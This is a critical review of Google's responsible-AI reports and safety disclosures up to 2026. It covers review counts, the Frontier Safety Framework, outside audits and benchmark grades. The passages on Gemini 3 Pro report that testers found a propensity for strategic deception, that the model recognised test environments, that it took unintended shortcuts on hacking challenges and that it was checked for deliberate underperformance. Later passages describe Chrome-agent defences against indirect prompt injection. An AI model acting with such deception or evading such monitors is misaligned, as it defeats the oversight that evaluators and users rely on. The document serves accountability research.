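The paper has one sentence on the risks themselves, and it is again about the work of Shevlane and colleagues. In the 2023 report, Google wrote that such evaluations were "likely to inform" decisions about training, deployment and security. In this paper, it wrote that it was using the research to inform these decisions. This claim is stronger because it describes present practice, but Google did not name a model it had tested or a decision the results had affected. A link to the framework would have shown readers how the research was supposed to guide decisions. Google had already announced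 the framework, so poor coordination seems a likelier explanation for the omission than secrecy.

The paper is more informative about the role of outside organizations. Google wrote that it had given bodies such as the UK AI Safety Institute access to some of its most capable models. A year later, there was a public dispute over whether the institute had tested a particular model.

### February 2025: tests without results

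Google DeepMind published the second version of the framework on 4 February 2025, the day Google announced its yearly report. The report describes the framework in two sentences. According to Google, it helps the company prepare for risks from "more powerful future AI models" and follows an approach proposed by the UK's AI Safety Institute. The description does not mention that the framework contains thresholds, or whether any existing model was close to one.

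Google also wrote that it had tested Gemini 1.5 Pro before launch for risks including hacking, persuasion, self-proliferation and harm to children. This was an odd choice of example, because the same report discusses Gemini 2.0, the next generation. Google did not give results for either model. It also listed tests of its Gemma models for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, again without scores.

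A year earlier, in March 2024, Google DeepMind had published detailed safety tests in *Evaluating Frontier Models for Dangerous Capabilities*, by Mary Phuong and colleagues. The researchers tested the first Gemini models in four areas: persuasion and deception, cybersecurity, self-proliferation, and a model's ability to reason about itself. In the persuasion tests, people talked to the models, and in the cybersecurity tests, the models tried to break into practice systems. For self-proliferation, the researchers measured how much help a model needed from a human expert to finish a task it could not complete alone.

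Phuong and colleagues found early warning signs but no strong dangerous capabilities, and they reported how each model performed. Their paper covers an older generation of models than Gemini 1.5 Pro, so it does not supply the results missing from the yearly report, but it weakens the argument that such results are too sensitive to publish. Google links to the paper in the February 2025 report but does not describe its findings.

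### The missing model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro

In the same report, Google wrote that it "regularly" publishes model cards and technical reports. It added that cards for its most capable models could help policy leaders "assess the safety of a model".

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro the next month and claimed that it beat competing models by "meaningful margins". On 9 April, Nolan and Kahn (2025) reported in *Google’s latest AI model is missing a key safety report* that Google had released the model without a safety report, apparently breaking promises it had made to the US government and at international summits. Google published a six-page model card about three weeks after the release. According to PauseAI's *Open Letter Background Information*, Google updated the card on 28 April to mention "third party external testers" but did not name them. A longer report followed in late June.

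On 29 August, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google DeepMind of "a troubling breach of trust" (Nolan, 2025, *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of 'breach of trust'*). The campaign group PauseAI published their open letter. According to TIME, the signatories included the former defence secretary Des Browne and the digital rights campaigner Beeban Kidron. PauseAI's page for the *Letter to Sir Demis Hassabis* (2025) now lists 63 parliamentarians.

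The letter relies on the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which Google signed in connection with a 2024 summit in Seoul. Signatories promised to report publicly on their models' capabilities and risks, and to disclose whether outsiders such as government institutes took part in testing. In its background document, PauseAI argues that the late model card violated only "the spirit" of one commitment, but that Google "explicitly violated" another by not saying whether governments were involved, even when reporters asked.

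The parliamentarians asked Google to adopt a fixed timetable for safety reports, which suggests that the original promise did not contain one and weakens the first complaint. The second complaint is stronger because Google had gone months without answering the simple factual question of whether a government institute had tested the model.

Google DeepMind replied that it stood by its testing and reporting and was keeping its commitments. Its models undergo checks "by U.K. AISI and other third-party testers", a spokesperson told Fortune, "and Gemini 2.5 is no exception". Five months after the release, this statement confirmed that the government institute had been involved. It did not name the other testers or give the dates of their tests, both of which the letter had requested.

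The dispute also depends on what counts as a release. Google called the early version a preview and said a fuller report would come with the final one. A company has some reason to wait until a model stops changing before writing a long report. But people could already use or misuse the preview, so the parliamentarians wanted Google to define deployment as the moment a model becomes publicly accessible.

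The dispute does not disprove Google's claim that it "regularly" publishes model cards, because the claim sets no deadline. Even if the card had taken six months, it would be hard to show that Google had broken its commitment. In the February 2026 report, Google wrote that it publishes model cards, without the word "regularly", and did not mention the dispute.

### The February 2026 report

Google wrote in the foreword to this edition that the report "focuses in particular on agentic and frontier risks". Agentic risks come from AI agents, which can do tasks such as shopping or browsing for a user. Richardson and King's blog post announcing the report repeats much of the foreword but leaves out this sentence.

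About 8 percent of the report's words cover frontier risk, and roughly another 10 percent cover the risks of agents. Nearly a quarter cover what AI can do for science, health, education and disaster relief, including separate case studies on floods and blindness. So the foreword exaggerates the report's focus on frontier risk, though this edition still covers the subject far more fully than any earlier one.

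The central passage is a case study of Gemini 3, which Google calls its "most secure model yet". Google wrote that the framework was central to its approach to releasing the model. It described the new threshold for harmful manipulation and linked to a separate report on why it judged the model safe to deploy. It also named several outside evaluators, an improvement on Gemini 2.5 Pro, whose outside testers were anonymous. But Google did not state in the case study that Gemini 3 had reached none of the thresholds, which was a favourable fact, and it also left out several unfavourable ones.

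Google was more specific about who decides than in the previous two editions. Google DeepMind's Launch Review forum "approves model releases", which implies that it can also refuse them. A combination of automated systems, central experts and other forums reviews the many applications built on the models. Google did not list the Launch Review forum's members, explain what evidence they need, or report whether they had ever delayed a model.

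The AGI Futures Council consists of senior Google managers and members of Alphabet's board. It has only an advisory role, making recommendations about the long-term opportunities and risks of artificial general intelligence (AGI), which usually means AI that can match people at most intellectual tasks. Its listed topics include "technical safety and security priorities", ambitious scientific projects and international standards.

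Google also summarized research that would have seemed out of place in the early editions. In April 2025 its researchers published an approach to building AGI safely. They assumed that highly capable AI could arrive by 2030, and considered both people using it to attack critical infrastructure and misaligned systems deceiving their users. In December other Google researchers considered whether AGI might emerge from a network of specialized agents that could each do little alone. They recommended safeguards for the whole network, such as "circuit breakers", because checking each agent separately might miss dangerous collective behaviour. Google's agreement with the UK AI Security Institute includes joint research on monitoring a model's written reasoning for problems.

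This is a more useful guide to what Google's researchers are working on than to Google's own models, because a company can publish a good paper on deceptive AI without following the paper's advice.

### What the framework report adds about hacking

The 25-page *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) from Google DeepMind dates from November 2025, the month Google launched the model. Its clearest difference from the yearly report concerns hacking. Google wrote in the yearly report that Gemini 3 had achieved gains in "improving protection against cyber misuse". The framework report shows that the model had also become much better at hacking.

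Google DeepMind first studied more than ten of the most damaging cyberattacks of the past 15 years. Specialists estimated how much each stage of an attack had cost and how much of the work AI could take over. Google DeepMind then worked with an outside partner to create 50 challenges that test separate skills, such as writing a program to exploit a known weakness. It rates 12 of them as hard, meaning suitable for an experienced professional.

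Gemini 2.5 models had solved 6 of these 12, and Gemini 3 Pro solved 11. It solved two of the 11 with a shortcut that the designers had not intended. Google DeepMind still counted both, because its specialists concluded from the logs that the model could probably have solved them without the shortcut.

This score put Gemini 3 Pro above the alert threshold, which Google DeepMind sets below the Critical Capability Level to get an early warning. Google DeepMind therefore also tested the model on 13 newer challenges, each simulating a complete multi-stage attack, and the model completed none of them. Specialists concluded that it had not reached the critical level, which requires enough help with major cyberattacks to cause additional expected harm on a severe scale. Google DeepMind kept its safeguards against cyber misuse in place as a precaution.

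The appendix helps readers to interpret these scores. Google DeepMind gave Gemini 3 Pro 75 attempts at each challenge and counted the challenge as solved if one attempt succeeded. If the attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability p, the chance of solving a challenge is:

1 − (1 − p)⁷⁵

A model that manages a task only 2 percent of the time has about a 78 percent chance of succeeding at least once in 75 attempts, so a score of 11 out of 12 does not mean that an attacker could rely on the model. Counting a single success as a pass also makes the score of zero on whole attacks more reassuring. If the model also had 75 attempts at each whole attack, it would have had about a 95 percent chance of completing any attack that it could manage 4 percent of the time.

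Google DeepMind also warned that it had given Gemini 3 Pro more steps and better tools than earlier models, so part of the increase from 6 to 11 may come from the test conditions. The company would be very unlikely to include this warning, or to describe the accidental shortcuts, if it had not run the tests.

Google DeepMind did not, however, state which score triggers the alert, or how many of the 13 whole attacks a model would have to complete to reach the critical level. Without these thresholds, an outsider can follow the reasoning but could not have predicted which result would have stopped the launch. Google DeepMind also called the results on those attacks preliminary.

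The framework report is also relevant to the dispute over Gemini 2.5 Pro. According to Google DeepMind, that model had already crossed the alert threshold for hacking, though it too fell short of the critical level. Google had therefore released a model with unusually strong hacking skills three weeks before publishing its model card. Google DeepMind did not say whether it knew about the alert when it released the model.

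### Other results missing from the yearly report

Google wrote in the yearly report that outside scrutiny "validates that our models adhere to the safety practices" in its framework, but the outside findings were less favorable than this suggests. Testers found that Gemini 3 Pro had "a substantial propensity for strategic deception in certain limited circumstances". Google DeepMind's own specialists accepted that this could affect users in rare situations. They thought severe harm very unlikely because it would require two abilities in which the model was weak. The model passed only 3 of 11 tests of working out and exploiting details of its own situation, and 1 of 4 tests of avoiding detection.

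That argument is reasonable as long as the model was performing as well as it could. Google DeepMind checked for deliberate underperformance and found none, but it found cases where the model recognized that it was in an artificial environment. The model wrote "My trust in reality is fading" in one training run that seemed contradictory or impossible.

The results on manipulation are also more mixed than a reader of the yearly report would expect. Google DeepMind recruited 610 people online. Some discussed a topic with a model instructed to change their minds, while others read flashcards with common arguments. Both Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro changed people's beliefs and behaviour more than the flashcards did on most measures. Gemini 3 Pro used manipulative techniques more often than the older model but was not significantly more effective, and neither came near the alert threshold.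 In the yearly report, Google explained the new manipulation threshold in several sentences but did not mention the experiment.

An earlier model, Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, had crossed the alert threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Google DeepMind could not at first rule out that it had reached the critical level, but did so after later analysis. It then revised the framework for this risk to measure expected real-world harm more directly, and Gemini 3 Pro did not trigger the alert under the new version. The revision may well be an improvement, since a model can score well on biology questions without helping anyone make a weapon. But because the framework changed, the lack of an alert is not evidence that Gemini 3 Pro was less capable than its predecessor. In the yearly report, Google wrote only that the updated framework "incorporates lessons from previous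 versions".

The yearly report names outside testers but gives no findings, so readers have to look for those in the framework report, which refers only to "third party evaluator(s)". Apollo Research specializes in deceptive AI, so it may have run the deception tests, but neither document confirms this. The framework report attributes the final decision to "Google's internal decision making processes", and only the yearly report names the Launch Review forum.

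### Where the newest information appears

Google DeepMind's frontier safety page refers readers to its safety reports for full results and to its model cards for summaries. These documents suit the subject better than a yearly report because the models and the rules change too quickly. Google DeepMind published version 3.1 of its Frontier Safety Framework on 17 April 2026, two months after the latest yearly report. According to the newsletter post *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, the new version adds Tracked Capability Levels, which trigger assessment and safeguards before a model reaches a critical level. It also requires stronger security against insiders and well-funded criminals.

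The most recent disclosure concerns the use of AI to build better AI. A model reaches the framework's Critical Capability Level for this if its use has made AI progress "substantially" faster than historical rates. In November 2025, Google DeepMind concluded that Gemini 3 Pro had not reached this level, because the model still scored well below the alert threshold on a set of research engineering tasks.

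In an interview published a year later, on 29 November 2026, Koray Kavukcuoglu, the laboratory's chief, described a much larger role for AI. *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (The News International, 2026) reports that he called recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps design, train and debug its successors, a major factor in the laboratory's growing capabilities.

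Both statements can be true, because Google DeepMind has released newer models since it tested Gemini 3 Pro. But Kavukcuoglu's general remark in an interview does not show whether any of these models has reached the critical level. AI may be a major help while progress stays close to its historical pace, or it may already have made progress substantially faster. Outsiders would need Google DeepMind's measurements over time to tell which.

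Someone who read only the yearly reports would not learn that Google treats the use of AI for AI research as a severe risk. In the February 2026 edition, Google listed cyberattacks, weapons and manipulation as examples of the dangers its framework covers, but left out AI research, the only other main category. Five pages later, it reported that AlphaEvolve, its AI agent for designing algorithms, had sped up the training of the Gemini models that power AlphaEvolve. Google presented this purely as a benefit.

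## What the reports' figures show about reviews and their outcomes

Google last published a count of its AI Principles reviews in its 2023 report, where the total was more than 500. Most earlier editions also contain a figure, but Google kept changing what it counted and over what period.

| Edition | Figure | Period | What Google counted |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Six-month update | About 100 | June to December 2018 | Reviews |
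| 2019 report | "hundreds" | One year | AI-related projects |
| 2020 report | "hundreds" | Since the 2019 report, at least 16 months | AI-related projects |
| 2021 report | No total, only "increases" on three topics | One year | Reviews and consultations |
| 2022 report | "hundreds" | 2022 | Ethics reviews by the central team |
| 2023 report | "more than 500", after Google "more than doubled" its reviews | 2023 | AI Principles reviews |
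| May 2024 paper | None | n/a | n/a |
| February 2025 report | None | n/a | n/a |
| February 2026 report | None | n/a | n/a |

In 2019 and 2020 Google counted projects instead of reviews, and a project can have several reviews. Both years it gave the count as "hundreds", which could mean anything from 200 to 999. The yearly rate could therefore have fallen by 85 percent or nearly quadrupled between the two editions.

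The increases Google reported in 2021 concerned surveillance, synthetic media, and technologies that detect or respond to emotions. Employees may have become quicker to ask for advice on these subjects, or Google may have started more projects involving them. The first would be a good sign for the review process, while the second would mean that reviewers had more risk to deal with.

### Working backwards from 2023

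Google has never given an exact total for 2022, but a reader can estimate it from what Google wrote a year later. If reviews more than doubled, then:

reviews in 2022 < reviews in 2023 / 2

If the 2023 total was just over 500, there were fewer than about 250 reviews in 2022. Google described the 2022 total as "hundreds", which normally means at least 200, so the number was probably between 200 and 250, or up to 300 if "more than 500" meant almost 600. This estimate depends on both editions counting the same thing. But the 2022 figure covers only the central team, while the 2023 figure might include reviews by other bodies, such as the cloud committees.

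Google conducted about 100 reviews in the second half of 2018, a rate of 200 a year. On these figures, its rate in 2022 was only slightly higher, although it had since trained many thousands of employees in the AI Principles and expanded the central team. Perhaps the first reviewers had a backlog to clear, or the later reviews were more thorough. Either way, the doubling in 2023 looks less impressive if the rate had hardly increased since 2018.

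Even an exact total would reveal little about how much of Google's work the reviewers saw. LaMDA alone had eleven reviews. At that rate, 500 reviews would cover about 45 projects, compared with 500 projects at one review each. Google also never said how many projects should have had a review. It was adding generative AI to most of its main products in 2023, so that number may have more than doubled too. Google claims to have reviewed every generative AI project, but the report does not define a project, so the claim does not show how much work was reviewed.

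Google also did not say how many people did the reviewing. If the number of reviewers stayed the same in 2023, they had less than half as much time for each review. The closest staffing figure is from 2022, when the number of volunteers who helped test products for fairness and human rights problems rose from 75 to 423. Volunteers could spend up to a day a week on the programme, so 423 did the work of at most 85 full-time employees. Google did not update the figure in 2023, but wrote that a company-wide pre-launch process was helping it handle more reviews, which suggests that the average review took less of a specialist's time.

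The 2023 report uses the phrase "more than doubled" two more times, both without a number. The first describes use of an internal website about the AI Principles. Employees made most of their review requests through this site, so the increase fits the growth in reviews. The second describes the number of product teams taking part in an ethics workshop, which Google wrote had more than doubled since 2021. Google had run the workshop for 15 teams in 2021 and had reached 34 by the end of 2022. If the count was a running total, it had already more than doubled by then, and the claim would have been true even if no team had attended in 2023.

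### What the reviewers decided

In the six-month update, Google wrote that most of the cases it had reviewed fitted the Principles, that it had modified some, and that it had held back a small number. Four years later, it listed three possible results of a review: approval, approval with recommendations, and "more holistic rework". The list does not include refusal, although Google had written in 2020 that its senior executives could stop a project. Google may have counted refusal as a kind of rework, or perhaps only the executives could refuse a project and the list covers only what ordinary reviewers could do.

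The 2022 report also contains the most specific statement about how often each result occurred. Google wrote that "the majority of reviews" end in approval for launch if the team follows the reviewers' suggestions. Out of 240 reviews, a majority could be anywhere from 121 to 239, and the rest might have been approvals without conditions, refusals or unfinished cases. The sentence directly follows a description of fairness consultations, so it may apply only to those. It also does not include the number of teams that followed the suggestions.

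For datasets and models, Google described the "consistent outcome" as creating and publishing documentation such as model cards. Outsiders can check this more easily because they can count the published cards, but they would also need to know how many datasets and models Google had reviewed.

Google has never published the share of projects it refused. That share would be an imperfect measure of strictness, because even strict reviewers could refuse very few projects. Reviewers and project teams worked through problems over several rounds, so a project that was unacceptable at first could be approved with changes, and a team might drop a hopeless idea before anyone made a decision. But without the figure, readers can't tell whether Google refuses no projects or one in ten, so they can't consider whether these explanations apply.

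Later editions are vaguer still. The February 2025 and February 2026 reports describe who decides on launches but do not list the possible results.

### Named decisions that restricted something

The reports don't give totals, but a reader can count the restrictive decisions that Google chose to describe. The table below includes refusals, pauses, withheld models and products limited to approved customers. It leaves out decisions repeated from earlier editions, ordinary content rules, and staged launches such as NotebookLM's.

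| Edition | Restrictive decisions | Number |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Six-month update | General-purpose facial recognition not offered | 1 |
| 2019 report | Code and models for copying voices withheld | 1 |
| 2020 report | All text-to-speech models kept closed; model from deepfake research withheld; Celebrity Recognition for vetted customers only | 3 |
| 2021 report | Credit product rejected; many custom credit deals declined; custom credit work paused; no language model to launch without a full review | 4 |
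| 2022 report | Imagen held back; generated people blocked in internal tests; LaMDA held back for testing | 3 |
| 2023 report | Universal Dubbing for authorized partners only | 1 |
| May 2024 paper | None | 0 |
| February 2025 report | None | 0 |
| February 2026 report | None | 0 |

The reports name 13 restrictive decisions in total. Google's figures for 2019, 2020, 2022 and 2023 add up to at least 1,100 reviews or reviewed projects, so the named decisions make up about 1 percent of the cases. The true share of restrictive decisions must be higher, because this count treats the "many" credit deals as one decision and excludes several refusals that the press reported but Google left out of its reports, including emotion-reading services. Nobody outside Google can tell whether the true share is 2 percent or 20 percent.

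The zeros in the last three rows are also hard to interpret. Reviewers may have stopped refusing proposals, or Google may have stopped reporting refusals. Clearer launch requirements may also have led teams to abandon risky ideas before formal review. The zeros do show that Google changed what it disclosed. Every edition up to 2023 includes at least one restrictive decision, and Google published the first edition with none soon after it broke up the Responsible Innovation team.

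A list like this also shows when restrictions began but not when they were eased. Within about a year, Google had eased all three in the 2022 row. It launched Bard, which was based on LaMDA; agreed to offer realistic images of people; and, by the end of 2023, was providing Imagen to cloud customers. These may all have been sensible decisions, made after more testing. But in the 2023 report Google presented none of them as a change to an earlier decision, so a reader had to compare two editions to notice.

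### Red-teaming exercises

The closest thing to a count of reviews in the latest two editions is the number of exercises by the Content Adversarial Red Team (CART). In February 2025, Google wrote that CART had conducted "over 150" exercises, without saying over what period. A year later, Google reported "over 350" in 2025.

This looks like rapid growth, but the rate depends on how long the first 150 took:

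| Time taken by the first 150 exercises | Yearly rate before 2025 | Increase to 350 in 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Six months | 300 | 17% |
| One year | 150 | 133% |
| Two years | 75 | 367% |

Google wrote in the May 2024 paper that it had built a "new team" to test generative AI products for content safety. If that team was CART, the first 150 exercises probably took about a year, and the number of exercises more than doubled. But an exercise has no fixed length. The work in 2025 covered text, audio, images, video and AI agents, so CART may have done far more than the numbers reflect, or it may have split the same amount of work into smaller exercises.

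The count of 350 red-teaming exercises also can't replace a count of reviews, because red teamers look for faults, while reviewers decide what to do about them. Google did not report how many exercises found a serious fault, how many faults it fixed before launch, or whether any exercise delayed a product. The count therefore doesn't show whether Google acted on the results.

### Research papers

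Google has published more figures on its research papers than on its reviews, and they are even harder to compare.

| Edition | Papers | Period | Category |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2019 report | 79 | One year | AI ethics, fairness, explainability, privacy and security |
| 2020 report | More than 200, including articles | Since the 2019 report | The same |
| 2021 report | More than 500 | Since 2018 | "responsible innovation" |
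| 2022 report | 166 | 2022 | Responsible AI |
| 2023 report | More than 200 | Since 2012 | Responsible AI, in an online database |
| May 2024 paper | More than 300 | Since 2012 | Responsible AI, in two online archives |
| February 2025 report | More than 300 | Not given | Responsible AI |
| February 2026 report | None | n/a | n/a |

If the categories in 2021 and 2022 were the same, Google had published at least 666 such papers by the end of 2022. In 2023 it gave the number since 2012 as more than 200. The figures don't strictly contradict each other, but the 2023 figure probably counts only a selection of the papers. In 2022 Google had mentioned a "curated" public collection of more than 200 papers on responsible AI, and the database it described in 2023 is probably the same one.

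The rise from 200 to 300 papers within about six months may not reflect new research. For the larger figure, Google referred readers to Google DeepMind's archive as well as the Google Research database, so it may have added Google DeepMind's papers to the count.

The series therefore doesn't show a trend. The only exact yearly figures are 79 and 166, and they are weak evidence that this research doubled because their categories may differ.

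The papers are useful work, but their number doesn't show whether Google reviewed its products properly. Google listed "300+" papers first on a page of the February 2025 report headed "Summary of our responsible AI outcomes to date". The page also lists Google's partnerships and certificates, $120 million for AI education, and the 19,000 security professionals who had filled in its questionnaire on AI risks, but it doesn't give the outcome of any review.

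The most precise figures in the February 2026 report describe benefits. Google reported nearly 1 million eye screenings, as well as flood warnings that helped more than 3,250 Nigerian households. Google can evidently collect detailed figures from several countries when it chooses to report them.

### Why Google might have dropped the count

Google has a reasonable case for no longer publishing the number of reviews. Leaving it out may be more honest than publishing it, because it is no longer clear what counts as one review. In 2018 a review meant that a small central team discussed a project and gave an answer. By 2023 Google was building reviews into its risk management and its ordinary launch process, and in 2026 it described a mixture of automated systems, central experts and separate forums for different applications. If software checks a new feature against forty requirements and a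 specialist looks at two of them, Google could count that as forty reviews, or one, or none. The total could rise from 500 to 20,000 without anybody examining anything more closely.

Confidentiality is a reasonable concern too. A description of a cancelled product could help a competitor or embarrass the customer who asked for it. Reviewers may also write less frankly if they expect outsiders to read their conclusions. If Google stopped only one project in a small category, such as medical devices, readers could identify it from the number alone.

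These are good reasons to change the figures and keep some details private, but they don't justify leaving the figures out entirely. If "review" no longer has a clear meaning, Google could count launches instead. In February 2025 Google wrote that it was developing its infrastructure to manage AI launches and monitor progress on reducing their risks, so it probably has most of the records it would need. A company-wide total of refused projects would not identify any of them. Google can also disclose more than totals, as it did in 2021 when it explained, without naming a customer, why it had turned down credit projects.

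### A table that would answer the criticism

A useful table would show at least how many launches needed a review, how many got one, what the reviewers decided, which cases went to senior executives, and how often decisions were later reversed. The numbers below are invented and do not describe any real company.

| Invented figures | Year 1 | Year 2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Proposed launches that needed a review | 800 | 1,500 |
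| Proposed launches reviewed | 600 | 900 |
| Reviews, including repeats | 720 | 1,350 |
| Outcome: approved unchanged | 180 | 450 |
| Outcome: approved with required changes | 360 | 405 |
| Outcome: sent back for rework | 36 | 27 |
| Outcome: refused or withdrawn | 24 | 18 |
| Escalated to senior executives | 30 | 45 |
| Escalated cases in which executives overruled reviewers | 3 | 15 |
| Approvals reversed after launch | 5 | 30 |

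The four outcomes add up to the number of proposed launches reviewed, so every reviewed launch is accounted for. The company would also have to publish its rule for deciding which launches need review, and recalculate earlier figures whenever it changed that rule. Otherwise it could improve its reported coverage by exempting more products.

If this company published only the number of reviews, it could announce an increase of 88 percent. Readers would not see that the share of proposed launches that got a review fell from 75 to 60 percent, or that the number without one tripled, from 200 to 600. Reviewers also required changes in 45 percent of cases, down from 60 percent, and approved half of the launches unchanged, up from 30 percent.

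As unchanged approvals rose, the share of approvals that the company reversed after launch also rose, from 0.9 to 3.5 percent. Executives overruled reviewers in a third of escalated cases, up from a tenth. A reader could reasonably conclude that the process had become weaker while the number of reviews nearly doubled. The rise in unchanged approvals would have looked like progress if reversals had fallen and executives had rarely overruled reviewers. It might then have meant that product teams had learned what reviewers wanted and were bringing them safer designs.

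## Outside checks and other companies' disclosures

Google has never published a table like that one, but it does cite outsiders' judgments to support some of its claims. On the "outcomes" page of the February 2025 report, Google lists a certificate under an international standard and a "mature" rating from another company. In its case study of the Gemma models, it says their safety results are within acceptable thresholds and one model did well on an outside benchmark. Readers can trace each of these four claims at least partway to its source.

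### The ISO certificate

ISO/IEC 42001 is a standard for AI management systems, meaning the policies, roles and procedures an organization uses to manage its AI. Auditors check whether the organization sets objectives, assigns responsibility, assesses risks and corrects problems. They also sample its records to see whether staff follow the procedures. A certificate is therefore decent evidence that Google has a working process, but not that any particular model is safe, because the standard doesn't set a safety threshold that models must meet. A company could knowingly accept a high risk, document the decision properly and keep its certificate.

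According to Google Cloud's *ISO/IEC 42001*, the standard "does not mandate specific AI controls". Manfra (2024) writes in *Google Cloud's commitment to responsible AI is now ISO/IEC certified* that the certificate gives customers further assurance that Google's AI services "meet the industry standards for quality, safety, and ethical considerations", but an audit of management procedures can't show that the services meet those standards.

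The certificate, which anyone can look up in a public database, covers Google Cloud Platform, Google Workspace and the Gemini app. It does not cover Search or Google DeepMind's decisions about which models to release. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, was more specific about its own certificate, naming the four services covered. A year later, it reported that a follow-up audit had found no problems.

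EY CertifyPoint (2026) certified Google's quality management under a different standard and cautioned on the certificate that certification based on samples has "inherent limitations." Google did not include a similar caution in its yearly report.

### The "mature" rating

The rating comes from Coalfire, a cybersecurity company that sells audits and advice. Manfra and Godfrey write in *Coalfire evaluates Google Cloud AI* that Google "invited" Coalfire to examine its processes. Neither company's account mentions payment, but the client normally pays for this kind of work.

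According to Pote, Shurbutt and colleagues (2024) in *Coalfire Partners with Google Cloud to Assess AI Governance and Security Risks*, Coalfire assessed Google's Vertex AI platform in late 2023. It divided the NIST AI Risk Management Framework into 72 objectives and assessed Vertex AI against each. For ISO/IEC 42001 it ran a readiness assessment, which is a rehearsal for a certification audit and ends with a list of major and minor gaps. Coalfire's staff conducted a series of interviews.

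Coalfire published neither the list of gaps nor the number of objectives that Google met. Pote and colleagues also do not mention a "mature" rating or a scale that includes one. In Google's post, the word appears in the headline and in a quotation from Ian Walters, a Coalfire assessor. He says that the Principles are more than ten years old and give Google "a mature foundation" for its work on AI. Google issued the Principles in 2018, so they were only about six years old at the time. Coalfire may have given Google a formal rating in private, but the public evidence for one is the use of "mature" in this post.

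Manfra and Godfrey also recommend that a company's AI principles "explicitly outline use cases that fall out of scope". In February 2025, Google removed the list of banned uses from its Principles on the same day it announced its yearly report, which cited Coalfire's rating. Coalfire had done its assessment while the list was still in the Principles.

Coalfire and Google do other business together. *Google Services and Workspace NIST SP 800-171r3 Compliance* (2024) gave Google's customers Coalfire's view of a separate set of security controls, and Coalfire (2026) announced that it would integrate one of its products with Google Cloud's. The later deal can't have influenced an assessment in 2023. But an assessor who hopes for repeat work has a reason to stay on good terms with the client, which is why the missing list of gaps matters.

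### Gemma's thresholds

Google wrote that Gemma's results were "within acceptable thresholds for meeting internal policies" and referred readers to the models' cards, which contain some actual figures. According to the Gemma 2 card, for example, the largest version solved 34 of 76 challenges in a public set of hacking exercises. Anyone can download Gemma and run the same exercises, so this is one of the easiest safety results to check in the material Google cites.

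The card doesn't include the threshold, which is the number of challenges Gemma would have had to solve for Google to consider the result unacceptable. An outsider could confirm the score of 34 without knowing whether the threshold was 35 or 70, or whether Google chose it before or after the test.

### Gemma's benchmark grade

Of the four claims, the one about the outside benchmark is the easiest to trace, and Google left out the most interesting part. The benchmark, AILuminate, measures how often a chat model gives harmful answers to prompts about 12 types of hazard, including violent crime, self-harm, hate and indiscriminate weapons. Other AI models judge the answers. MLCommons, an industry consortium, runs it and publishes the grades.

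Google wrote only that "a Gemma model achieved strong external results". In MLCommons' *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model*, Gemma 2 9b received "Very Good", the second-highest of five grades, and Gemini 1.5 Pro received "Good", one grade lower. Google mentioned only Gemma's result, although Gemini was its main family of models and had far more users.

MLCommons grades systems relative to a reference model, which combines the two best-performing small open models. A system earns "Very Good" if it gives fewer than half as many harmful answers as the reference, and "Good" if it gives between half as many and one and a half times as many. Gemma 2 9b is a small open model, so its results may have helped to set the reference. If so, the comparison was stricter than it looks and the grade is more impressive.

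According to MLCommons, the benchmark is limited because its prompts are artificial, each test consists of a single prompt, and the imagined user has at most moderate knowledge. It therefore measures little of what an expert could get out of a model over a long conversation. The result also depends on the language, and MLCommons graded Gemma 2 9b only "Good" on the French version.

*Risk Management for Mitigating Benchmark Failure Modes* (2025) studies how benchmarks can mislead people. It began with problems that AILuminate's developers found in an earlier version of their benchmark, which could have given users a false sense of safety. More than 100 researchers and engineers then worked on fixing these problems and found many more. This reflects well on the developers, though some of the additional problems have no solution.

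Google discloses in its report that it is a founding member of MLCommons, and *AILuminate* (2025), the paper introducing the benchmark, lists Google DeepMind among its many authors' employers. The paper also lists Nvidia and Meta, and rival companies would probably notice if the test favoured Google. MLCommons requires anyone publicizing a grade to include a footnote with the date of retrieval, and its sample sentence names both the system and the grade. Google's case study doesn't give the date, the system or the grade.

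### What outside graders conclude

Two well-known indexes compare Google's disclosure with other AI developers'. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for strict limits on advanced AI, publishes the AI Safety Index. Its staff collect evidence on each company from public documents and a questionnaire, and a panel of independent experts grades the companies in areas such as risk assessment, current harms, governance and information sharing. Stanford researchers lead the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which lists 100 facts a developer could disclose about its flagship model, such as the sources of its training data, and awards one point for each fact disclosed.

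| Index and edition | Google | Anthropic | OpenAI | Meta |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI Safety Index, December 2024 | D+ | C | D+ | F |
| AI Safety Index, July 2025 | C− | C+ | C | D |
| AI Safety Index, December 2025 | C | C+ | C+ | D |
| Transparency Index, October 2023 | 40 | 36 | 48 | 54 |
| Transparency Index, May 2024 | 47 | 51 | 49 | 60 |
| Transparency Index, December 2025 | 41 | 46 | 35 | 31 |

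Google's safety grade rose with each of these editions but stayed below Anthropic's. Google's transparency score fell from 47 in 2024 to 41 in December 2025, almost exactly the average for the 13 companies, while IBM scored 95. The Stanford team had changed many of the 100 questions in between, so the drop doesn't prove that Google became more secretive.

The indexes measure different things. A company could get 100 points for transparency by fully describing a dangerous model. The safety grades come closer to what most readers want to know, but they depend on the panel's judgment and on the institute's questions, which reflect its concern about extreme risks. In July 2025, none of the seven companies got higher than a D for its plans to keep control of AI that surpasses humans.

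Google's yearly reports can't raise either score much. The Stanford index requires facts about one model, and the yearly reports contain few of those. A safety panel would presumably find more to grade in the Frontier Safety Framework and the reports on individual models.

### Claims about agents and later tests

In the February 2026 report, Google described its safeguards for Chrome's AI agent, which can carry out tasks on websites. A second model blocks actions that don't match what the user wanted. The agent can access only data related to its task. A classifier checks each page for hidden instructions meant to take control of the agent, an attack called indirect prompt injection. The user has to confirm payments, social media posts and the use of passwords.

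Anyone using Chrome could refute the last of these claims by catching the agent making a purchase without asking. The other claims are specific about the design, but Google didn't report how often the classifier misses an attack or the second model approves a bad action. Google also described a sandbox where it can test agents on a copy of online services without affecting the real internet, and "Buddy Agents" that monitor the agent under test. It was still introducing the Buddy Agents when it published the report.

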